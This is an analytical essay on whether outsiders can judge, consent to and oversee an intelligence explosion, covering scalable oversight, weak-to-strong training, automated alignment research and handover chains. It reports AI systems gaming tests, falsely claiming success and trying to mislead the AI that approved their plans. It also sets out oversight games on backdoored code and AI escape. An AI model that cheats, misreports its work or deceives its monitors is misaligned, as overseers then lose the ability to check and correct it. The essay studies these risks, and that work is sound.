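Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a problem for someone deciding whether to change. On Paul's account of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it. Paul thinks people have to judge this by imagining it, and that they can't imagine a kind of experience they have never had. The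 person therefore can't put a number on this part of the value, which could be large enough to outweigh everything they do know.

Her own solution is for the person to ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, rather than whether it would be good. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown quality of a life can outweigh all its other values, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. The solution also doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, such as gaining a new sense and running as software, because she would discover something either way.

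A simpler reply is to ask people who have already changed. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 50. Of 100 people with a certain brain implant, 60 rate their new lives at 80 and 40 rate theirs at 20. If she has no reason to think she differs from them, the expected value of the implant is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56,

so she should accept it. Richard Pettigrew is among the philosophers who think that testimony can make such a choice rational. She doesn't know how much she will like the new life, but decision theory exists to deal with uncertainty.

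Paul objects that a choice made this way isn't authentic, because it isn't based on the woman's own understanding of the life she is choosing. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the example of durian, a fruit whose smell some people compare to dead rats. A newcomer can't learn from that description what durian is like or whether she will enjoy it. Choosing without such understanding seems tolerable if the reports are good, since patients often choose operations by asking how earlier patients got on.

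It is harder to know whether the reports apply to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that someone can't rely on an overall rate unless she knows she isn't an exception. Suppose the woman is a musician, and only one in ten musicians with the implant rated the new life at 80, while the rest rated it at 20. The expected value for her is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26, and she should refuse. The first person to have the implant would have no reports to rely on, and the second would have only one, probably from someone unusually adventurous.

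Other philosophers think people can imagine more than Paul allows. Someone who has helped raise a much younger brother, for example, knows something about being a parent. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative experiences no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is encouraging for changes that resemble something people already know, such as having a better memory. But such evidence can come only from changes people have been through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the appeal to similar experiences is weakest when someone gains or loses a whole sense, and merging with a copy of oneself is at least as strange.

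Even if a person knew exactly how the new life would feel, she would still have to settle whose values should decide. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand. Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise in which a person gives some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and chooses the option with the best weighted average.

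To keep the sum simple, leave out her past selves. Suppose the woman would go on rating her life at 50 if she stayed as she is. By her present values, the changed life is worth only 20, because she would stop caring about music. By the values she would have afterwards, it is worth 90. If w is the weight she gives her present values, the changed life scores

20w + 90(1 − w).

This is more than 50 only if w is below about 0.57. With equal weights the changed life scores 55, so she should change. If she gives her present values two-thirds of the weight, it scores about 43, so she should stay as she is.

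The calculation assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale, which is doubtful even when a woman of 30 thinks about herself at 60. A mind capable of a thousand times as much pleasure might rate its life at 90,000, and then giving its values almost any weight would decide the matter in its favour. If each copy's values counted separately, it could also strengthen its case by making more copies of itself. Pettigrew's method was meant for human lives, and outsiders could not safely use it here without some limit on such claims.

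### Who counts as outside

So far, those who changed and those who didn't have been two separate groups. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next explosion will grow out of societies of people and AI systems, and that it almost certainly won't come from a single mind improving itself. They think intelligence has always been collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what his system did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

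They call teams that combine people and machines "centaurs." A person could move in and out of such teams several times a day, perhaps directing many AI agents in the morning and being one of many people using a single AI in the afternoon. AI agents can already split into copies, give the copies separate tasks and recombine the results, which is a modest version of what Vinge expected of superhuman minds.

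Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with colleagues. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced something like debates between different points of view in their chains of thought, and these debates helped explain their accuracy on hard problems. This suggests that disagreement improves reasoning, even inside one model, but not that a person who works with such a model comes to share its understanding.

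Their historical argument also has a gap. Earlier leaps in intelligence, such as those that followed language and writing, came from better organisation, but people had no other option because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain. Engineers can enlarge and copy AI systems, so the next leap need not follow the old pattern.

Hutter's division also still partly holds. A woman who directs a thousand agents is taking part, but her brain is no faster than before, so she remains an outsider in his sense. Hutter called his scenarios caricatures, though, and expected a real software society to contain faster and slower minds. A slow mind might find the fast ones nearly as hard to follow as we would.

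The scribe shows that someone can take part in a process without understanding it. He also had some power over it, since he could refuse to enter a false figure, while a farmer who owed grain could only complain. Evans and colleagues want people to keep this kind of influence through institutions with well-defined roles. They note that a courtroom depends on the roles of judge, attorney and jury, not on who fills them. For someone who will never be an insider, holding such a role may matter more than being able to understand the minds around her.

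### Judging and consenting

John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. By this standard, only people who had changed could judge whether changing was worthwhile. But the podcast Mindscape, introducing an interview with Paul, points out that we can't learn from their answers whether the choice is good from the standpoint of those who haven't made it.

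The change itself may also make people approve of it. Suppose 95 per cent of people would praise a good change afterwards, and 90 per cent would praise a bad one that left them contented. An outsider who initially thought good and bad equally likely, then heard one person praise the change, should raise the probability that it was good from 50 to only 51 per cent. If a bad change left people's judgement intact, so that only 20 per cent praised it, the same praise should raise the probability to 83 per cent.

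Outsiders could get better evidence from changes that people can undo. Someone who tried a new sense for a month and then gave it up could judge it by her old values, though she might not remember the experience well. Before a change, people could also write down what they would count as a failure, such as losing interest in their children, and ask relatives to check for it.

A person may consent to each step of a change without consenting to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how love can transform people through steps that are not transformative in themselves, such as a smile or a cup of coffee. A person could likewise accept twenty small upgrades and end up with a mind she would have refused if a doctor had offered it all at once. A rule that made her stop and reconsider after every few upgrades would help, as long as she could still reverse them.

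Some people would have no chance to consent, because if a fast brain link works well only when the brain grows around it, as Vinge's proposed embryo experiments suggest, other people would have to choose it before the user was born. Parents already make a comparable decision when they choose surgery that gives a deaf child some hearing. They can ask deaf and hearing adults about their lives, but the parents of the first child with a new kind of mind couldn't ask anyone who had grown up with one.

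Outsiders don't need to know what a changed life is like to have a say in how it affects them. A passenger who has never smoked can reasonably object to smoke in a railway carriage. Hutter expected people to value life less once they could copy themselves. Someone with a backup from yesterday might risk death for an afternoon's fun, since he would expect to lose only a day. Outsiders could understand this reasoning and still want to prevent him from setting safety rules for their roads.

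Outsiders could also lose their voting power if software citizens copied themselves. In a country of 10 million voters, one software citizen could outvote everybody else by making slightly more than 10 million copies of herself, if each copy had a vote. Outsiders could forbid this while they were still the majority. If they waited until the copies could vote on the rule, they might be unable to pass it, which would be a form of lock-in.

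Even if outsiders kept the right to decide, they might have no real power. In the best future Vinge could imagine, people become their own successors and treat those who stay behind kindly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Outsiders could test their authority by refusing something that the changed people wanted and seeing whether it happened anyway. But a refusal that held wouldn't prove they had authority, because a patient superintelligence could let them win a few times.

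## Supervising and delegating without full understanding

During an intelligence explosion, outsiders might keep every formal power over AI systems but understand only part of what the systems propose. A right to refuse is of limited use to people who can't tell which proposals to refuse, so outsiders' influence would then depend on how much they could check.

### Where checking is easier than finding

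Guessing the combination of a four-digit lock takes about 5,000 attempts on average, but checking a proposed combination takes only one. With eight digits, guessing takes about 50 million attempts, and checking still takes one. Problems like this get harder to solve without getting much harder to check, so people could supervise a system that was far better at solving them than they were.

People can check some work without fully understanding it, including a lot of code and mathematical proofs whose steps a computer can verify. For example, anyone can test a program that puts names in alphabetical order by giving it some lists and looking at the results. But a program that has memorised the ten lists in a published test will pass that test and may fail on an eleventh list, so a careful tester keeps some lists secret.

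AI systems do take shortcuts of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its attempts. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every claim of success as false. If a task might have had a solution, they would have had to check the work much more closely.

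Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if experts agree on what counts as success and can verify it. "Fuzzy" tasks have no such standard, although people can judge some of them easily. For example, most of us can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium they thought carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

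Research strategy is a fuzzy task. Suppose an AI system advises a laboratory to spend three years on one line of research and to drop another. The directors can check the budget in an afternoon, but they need three years to find out whether the research succeeds, and even then they won't know what the other line would have produced. If a plan's main effects take 30 years to appear, the people who approved it may retire before anyone can tell whether they were right.

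The difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks matters more for safety research than for making systems more capable. A developer who wants a more capable model can train one, run a standard test and compare the scores. But she can't give a model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. She has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the real case.

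She also has to combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong may be about one in 20. If she treats the papers as independent, she could check each one carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident.

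### An AI that builds a smarter AI

AI systems would face a similar problem. By Vinge's principle, a system that builds a smarter successor can't predict exactly what the successor will do, so it has to approve the design without a list of the successor's future actions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

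A lorry owner does something similar when he fits a device that limits the engine to 90 kilometres an hour. He doesn't know which roads the driver will take, but he knows that the engine won't push the lorry past 90 on any of them. The parent would need a guarantee of the same form:

for every situation s and every action a, if the successor does a in s, then a is acceptable in s.

Logicians write this as

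∀s ∀a [Does(s, a) → Acceptable(s, a)].

The symbol ∀, a quantifier, means "for every". The letters s and a are placeholders that the parent never has to fill in. Arbital's general rule is that what the successor senses, thinks and does should appear only inside quantifiers, never as particular cases the parent has worked out.

Somebody still has to define "acceptable". Soares and Fallenstein suggest that engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war would be a different kind of problem, because a general has to invent strategies that the people who wrote the rules never considered.

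If the parent does have a good definition, it might design the successor to act only after proving that an action is acceptable. The successor's actions are then guaranteed to be acceptable if everything it proves is true. If the two systems use the same rules of logic, the parent seems to need only to accept that its own reasoning is sound, and therefore that its successor's is too.

Unfortunately, a set of rules that fully endorses itself in this way can prove anything. To see why, let S be the sentence "If the rules prove S, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose the rules prove S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so they also prove that they prove S. From these two results, they prove that the moon is made of cheese. Because the rules include the principle that whatever they prove is true, it would then follow that the moon is made of cheese.

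So far, this shows only that *if* the rules prove S, then the moon is made of cheese. But S is exactly that statement, and the argument used only the rules, so the rules do prove S. They therefore also prove that the moon is made of cheese. This is the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. A parent can safely vouch for a successor that uses weaker rules than its own, but then each generation has to accept weaker rules than the last.

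Soares and Fallenstein reported only partial solutions in 2014. They granted that real systems would mostly reason with probabilities rather than proofs, but noted that early attempts to combine logic with probability had met many of the same difficulties. The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but a parent might still be 99.9 per cent confident in its successor based on tests and experience, much as people trust their own arithmetic without having proved that arithmetic is consistent.

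Insiders may therefore have their own reasons to proceed carefully. But the parent's problem is to ensure that its successor pursues the parent's goal. If that goal already differs from what people intended, even a perfect solution will pass the same mistake on to the successor.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People will need to train systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers can't yet study this directly with superhuman systems, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues used a stand-in, training a stronger AI model on labels produced by a weaker one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the aim as finding out whether the stronger model could surpass the weaker one.

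A supervisor can teach a more capable student, because the student already has the ability and needs only to learn what to use it for. For example, a driving instructor with slow reflexes can teach a student with fast ones. The risk is that the student also copies the supervisor's mistakes.

Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

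If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the answers right, and the student gets 75 per cent after learning from the teacher but could get 90 per cent with perfect training, then the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the weak teacher represents humans and the strong student future systems much smarter than humans.

In April 2026, Anthropic asked its own AI to look for better training methods. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in seven days,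 while the nine copies reached 0.97 in five. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

According to gentic.news, the score of 0.97 came from small Qwen models, but the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production version of Claude Sonnet.

More fundamentally, nobody can calculate a PGR without knowing the right answers and the student's best possible score. Anthropic knew both, so the copies of Claude could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. People who train a system on questions that no human can answer won't have an answer key. The experiment shows that AI can be very good at a clearly scored version of a problem that is hard to score in practice.

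### Automating the repair of known faults

Researchers already have tests for some faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines ten of these faults, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours finding ways to retrain a small AI model.

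In each round, an agent read what the others had found, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After another AI approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score based on three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method had closed. They then combined the fractions by multiplying them and taking a root (the geometric mean). Fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not make up for ignoring one test by doing well on the others.

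The researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents. On that test, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the repairs were partial. In two full runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best result, by contrast, was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a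 human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

The researchers' monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The true rate may be higher because the monitors may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

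In another experiment, a slightly weaker system helped train a stronger one, as people would have to do. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on Sonnet's best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

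This is encouraging evidence that a small gap in ability need not prevent useful supervision. But the two models were only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no test to work toward when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written one.

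The same model did worse on open-ended work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a study of open research problems in which experts rejected both papers by an agent running on Opus 4.8. In another evaluation, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had already passed an automated review. Newer systems may well do better. On 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as analysing data and fitting models, Opus 4.8 scored 10 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent. Astra's score is strong evidence of skill at such tasks, but weaker evidence of good judgement about which research is worth doing.

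### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker supervisors, often with AI's help, judge the work of stronger systems. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such oversight works by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the models as chess organisations rate players, then estimated how an overseer would do against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would score 91 per cent of the points.

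| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the opponent has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other figures but barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All the figures are projections from single games that Engels and colleagues ran between pairs of models. They fitted curves to the results and calculated what would happen if overseers used the best number of intermediate steps. The models are from 2025 or earlier and were hostile only because the researchers had told them to be.

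The games differed in who benefited from greater intelligence. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better. People who design oversight systems have some choice of game, and they should prefer one in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent.

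Intermediate steps can help a great deal in a game that favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer would beat an equally capable opponent 99 per cent of the time, an advantage worth 800 points. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, the advantage disappears and the overseer wins half the time. But it could instead oversee a system 200 points stronger, which then oversees one 200 points stronger than itself, and so on for four steps. At each step the overseer has a net advantage of 600 points and wins 96.9 per cent of the time, so all four steps succeed with probability

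0.969⁴ ≈ 0.88.

In a game that favours neither side, adding intermediate steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. One step of 800 points succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, while four steps of 200 points all succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time. People therefore can't rely on a long chain of overseers to make up for a weak method of oversight.

Some methods try to make the overseer's job easier by dividing it up. In one form of debate, two AI systems argue about a long chain of reasoning until they reach a single step that the answer depends on, and a person judges only that step. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with using this to decide whether a new model is safe. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on one another, like the ten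 papers that shared a theory, and no existing method combines them well.

### Fifty handovers

Many plans for aligning superintelligence use a chain of this kind. People make sure that a first AI system is trustworthy, then use it to help align a second that is slightly more capable, which helps with a third. If each handover preserves the intended goal with probability p, and the handovers are independent, the goal survives n of them with probability pⁿ. After fifty handovers, p = 0.99 gives

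0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

and p = 0.999 gives 0.95. Small differences in reliability that nobody would notice in a single handover become very important over fifty.

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life. If each handover has a 0.99 chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal has survived falls to one half after 69 handovers. That takes about 17 years if a company replaces its systems every three months, and 16 months if an intelligence explosion shortens the interval to a week. People can therefore gain time by making handovers less frequent, even if they never make them more reliable.

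The result depends heavily on the assumption that handovers succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the company uses the same method every time, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the method always works and a 1 per cent chance that it never does. The goal then survives all fifty handovers with probability 0.99, so the formula's figure of 0.61 is too pessimistic.

Assuming a constant p can also hide one dangerous handover. If 49 handovers each succeed with probability 0.999 and one succeeds with probability 0.64, the probability that all 50 succeed is again about 0.61. The dangerous handover might be the first to a system that can tell when people are testing it, or the first to a system whose work nobody can evaluate. People who had seen 40 successful handovers before it might feel very confident despite having learned almost nothing about the dangerous one.

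The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If people catch and repair nine out of ten bad handovers before the new system takes over, the effective failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of success over fifty handovers rises from 0.61 to 0.95.

Correction can also come later. Suppose that each handover loses an intact goal with probability 0.01 and restores a lost one with probability 0.2. Over a long chain, the share of systems with the right goal no longer falls towards zero. It levels off at

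0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95.

But the chance that at least one of the fifty handovers goes wrong is still about 39 per cent. That risk is tolerable if people can repair the damage done by a system with the wrong goal. If the system can do something irreversible, or prevent anyone from restoring the goal, corrections may come too late. In most sciences, people find mistakes by building on one another's work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety researchers should rely on this, because a mistaken verdict could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

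Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in automated research to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers who train a system to produce work that reviewers approve remove only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming the file for a test of hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. They accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mostly about the future.

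Researchers could measure how often a convincing AI report is wrong by giving AI systems research projects that people finished after the systems' training data ended. Humans would know how each project turned out, but the systems wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then having a second AI try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. If its predictions were accurate, the short version would probably have kept most of what mattered, and people would have far less to check.

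### Examining the people who approve the work

People can correct a mistake only if someone understands the work well enough to notice it. Bodkin and colleagues propose what they call comprehension audits, which would test whether the employees responsible for a piece of research understand what they approved. Existing audits of AI companies examine their systems, documents and procedures.

The auditors would choose a "contribution", such as an experiment, a change to a training method or a new dataset. It might consist of hundreds of runs by AI agents. The employees who directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, however little they did themselves. The auditors would prepare in secret, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a doctoral oral exam. The employees could use AI to find and display their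 work, but not to analyse it or answer questions about it.

They would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way, and be familiar with the main findings. They wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. The group would pass if, for each important question, at least one member could give an adequate answer. The auditors would also look for evidence that the group had this understanding when it approved the work.

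A group that failed would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal releases, until it fixed the problem. If its understanding fell short only in a less important part of the work, it might get a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement. It could still pass with a few minor gaps. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The group could appeal, but the restrictions would usually stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to be penalized for a failure, because employees who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

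No company has tried this. The proposed pilot would involve two auditors and about 22 audits over three months, taking roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's. It would test whether auditors agree with one another and whether the process takes a manageable amount of time. It couldn't fully test whether the audits work, because if nobody failed, that could mean either that everyone understood their work or that the questions were too easy.

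Several things could make the audits ineffective. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access have a reason to pass its staff, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a system in which the company can't choose its auditor. Auditors also need expertise in frontier AI, and few people outside AI companies have it. Employees might learn to give fluent accounts of work that an AI had explained to them. Follow-up questions would expose some of this, but if the AI's explanation was wrong in a way that neither the staff nor the auditors could detect, a group might pass while believing something false.

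The exemption for models' inner workings is reasonable, but it excludes much of what outsiders would want to know. A team could understand every step of a training method and still not know that the method had produced a model with the wrong goal. Passing the audit would show that people could still change the method if someone discovered the problem.

The audits would also tie the speed of research to the speed at which people can learn. A company that had to pass them couldn't let its agents' work get far ahead of what its staff understood, at least on important work. If its systems eventually devised a training method that no human could follow, even the most diligent group would fail the audit. The company would then have to give up either the method or the audits, and it would be more tempted to give up the audits if its competitors had never agreed to them.

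## Planning for an outcome that cannot be foreseen

Audits, voting rules and tests of authority are worth arranging beforehand only if people can tell which arrangements would help. Under the strict reading of Vinge's claim, the one Bostrom criticised, they can't, because nobody could foresee what effects a present act would have after the Singularity. People could still compare acts, but only by their effects before it.

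Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who studies future technologies, complained that many discussions stopped at "we cannot predict anything", much as religious discussions stop at the will of God, and that the idea left many people feeling helpless. Damien Broderick, who reported the complaint, added that people who put off thinking about the subject because it seemed too frightening or too silly would lose their chance to influence what happens.

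### What a plan needs

Parents teach a child to read without knowing what she will read at forty. They only have to think that her life will probably go better if she can read than if she can't. A government choosing between two rules for AI companies, A and B, is in much the same position. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that the long-run future goes well under each rule, and let g and b be the values of a good future and a bad one. The expected advantage of rule A is

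(p_A − p_B) × (g − b).

If the chance of a good future is 52 per cent under rule A and 50 per cent under rule B, then A is better by 2 per cent of the difference between a good future and a bad one, whatever those futures contain. The government needs a reason to think A's chance is higher. For example, A might make companies test whether a system follows instructions before letting it design its successor. The government can have that reason without knowing what the successor will build.

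Ignorance makes this kind of planning pointless only if the chance of a good outcome is exactly the same under every rule people could choose. Someone who knew that would know that nothing people do now affects what happens after the Singularity, which would be a very surprising thing to know. A more modest sceptic could say that the chances probably differ but nobody can tell which rule has the better one. This objection is much stronger, and it applies to some choices more than others.

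The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that unpredictability is unique to the Singularity. He writes that if a singularity is a point past which people can't predict, then the stock market is a never-ending singularity, and so is most of the weather. People still plan for both. Farmers can insure their crops against hail they can't predict, and a pension fund can buy shares in several hundred companies if it can't pick next year's best one.

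One of Szabo's readers replied that people know a good deal about markets and weather, such as roughly how much share prices swing. The farmer's insurer has decades of hail records, but nobody has records of earlier intelligence explosions. The same reader thought that the only way to do better than a blind guess about the Singularity is to intervene to make the prediction more likely to come true. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict where a river will run in fifty years can build an embankment to hold it there, instead of relying on a study of its past course.

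### Singular points

In his 1873 *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for situations in which a tiny cause has an enormous effect. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* applies his idea to superintelligence. An imperceptible deviation can decide which of two valleys a traveller on the watershed goes down, so nobody can predict where she will end up. The chapter concludes that people must act before the Singularity passes beyond their influence.

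People at a singular point have leverage, but they need some foresight to benefit from it. The traveller's path is unpredictable because the deviations are too small to notice. If she deliberately walks fifty paces east, she can be confident of reaching the eastern valley, provided she knows which way is east. In thick fog without a compass, her steps affect where she ends up just as much, but she can't tell which way to walk.

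A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose a push changes the chance of a good future by d percentage points, up or down, and let q be the probability that it goes in the intended direction. Its expected effect is

d × q − d × (1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

| Push | d | q | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, direction unknown | 20 points | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large, direction slightly clearer | 20 points | 0.6 | 4 points |
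| Small, direction nearly certain | 2 points | 0.95 | 1.8 points |

A year of study that raised q from 0.5 to 0.6 for the large push would therefore be worth more than making the small push, as long as the study finished before the rock started to roll.

Vinge thought people could set the initial conditions for an intelligence explosion, but he expected its start to surprise even the researchers involved, who might protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If he was right, someone could start it without knowing, and everyone else would find out afterwards. That is a reason to make some decisions early, while people still know they are making them.

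### Who sets the values

If Bostrom's track hypothesis is right, the starting values of the first superintelligence would matter most, because they would determine the outcome. Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would favour the dangerous version. His argument depends on how much such rules reduce a system's ability. Buyers prefer cars with brakes, and a company may likewise pay more for an AI system that won't delete its files.

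More immediately, developers don't reliably know how to give a system the values they want. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The introduction to his November lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) summarises his view that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the arithmetic above, d is large and q is uncomfortably close to a half.

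I. J. Good suggested another way to influence how superior minds behave, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the rule wonderful but admitted that its game-theoretic payoff was hard to state. People's kindness to cattle wouldn't by itself give a superintelligence a reason to be kind to people. That kindness might matter if the system learned its values from human conduct, but it would then learn from the rest of human conduct too.

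Who builds the AI also matters, and at present there are few builders. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, says in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that fewer than ten people could probably slow the whole process down if they agreed to. Such a small group can coordinate more easily, but it also means that everyone else has influence mainly through its members.

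Chan and colleagues worry that a small group could gain much more power during an intelligence explosion. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can check a group's power only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive lead, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

Sandberg doubted in the 1990s that any technology would give its first owner unlimited power. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop every rival project, able to detect such projects, and willing to use force even against desperate opponents. The United States had nuclear weapons before anyone else and did not gain such power. But an intelligence explosion could meet the first two conditions much more easily than the atomic bomb did, because the systems that gave a state its lead could also look for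 rival projects.

### What a fast mind has to wait for

Several of Vinge's critics expected the physical world to slow a superintelligence down. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked in 1998 that a "resistive term", such as friction, can make any singularity non-singular. However far a group of minds went beyond everyone else's view, they would still need power and spare parts, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get them. Max More, a philosopher in the same discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and so would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

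The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. If AI spreads at a similar speed, outsiders will have many chances to correct mistakes, because hospitals, banks and regulators will each decide what to allow.

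This argument works well for hospitals but less well for AI companies, which went from writing nearly all their code by hand to delegating most of it to AI in well under two years. A company can change its research process without getting a regulator's approval or rebuilding a factory. The new systems might begin to act directly on the rest of the economy while it was still adopting an earlier product.

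Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even superhuman systems from greatly speeding up technology as a whole. But they point out that physical delays can slow defence more than attack. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and inject each person. Defence might keep pace with attack in computer security, where both are mostly digital.

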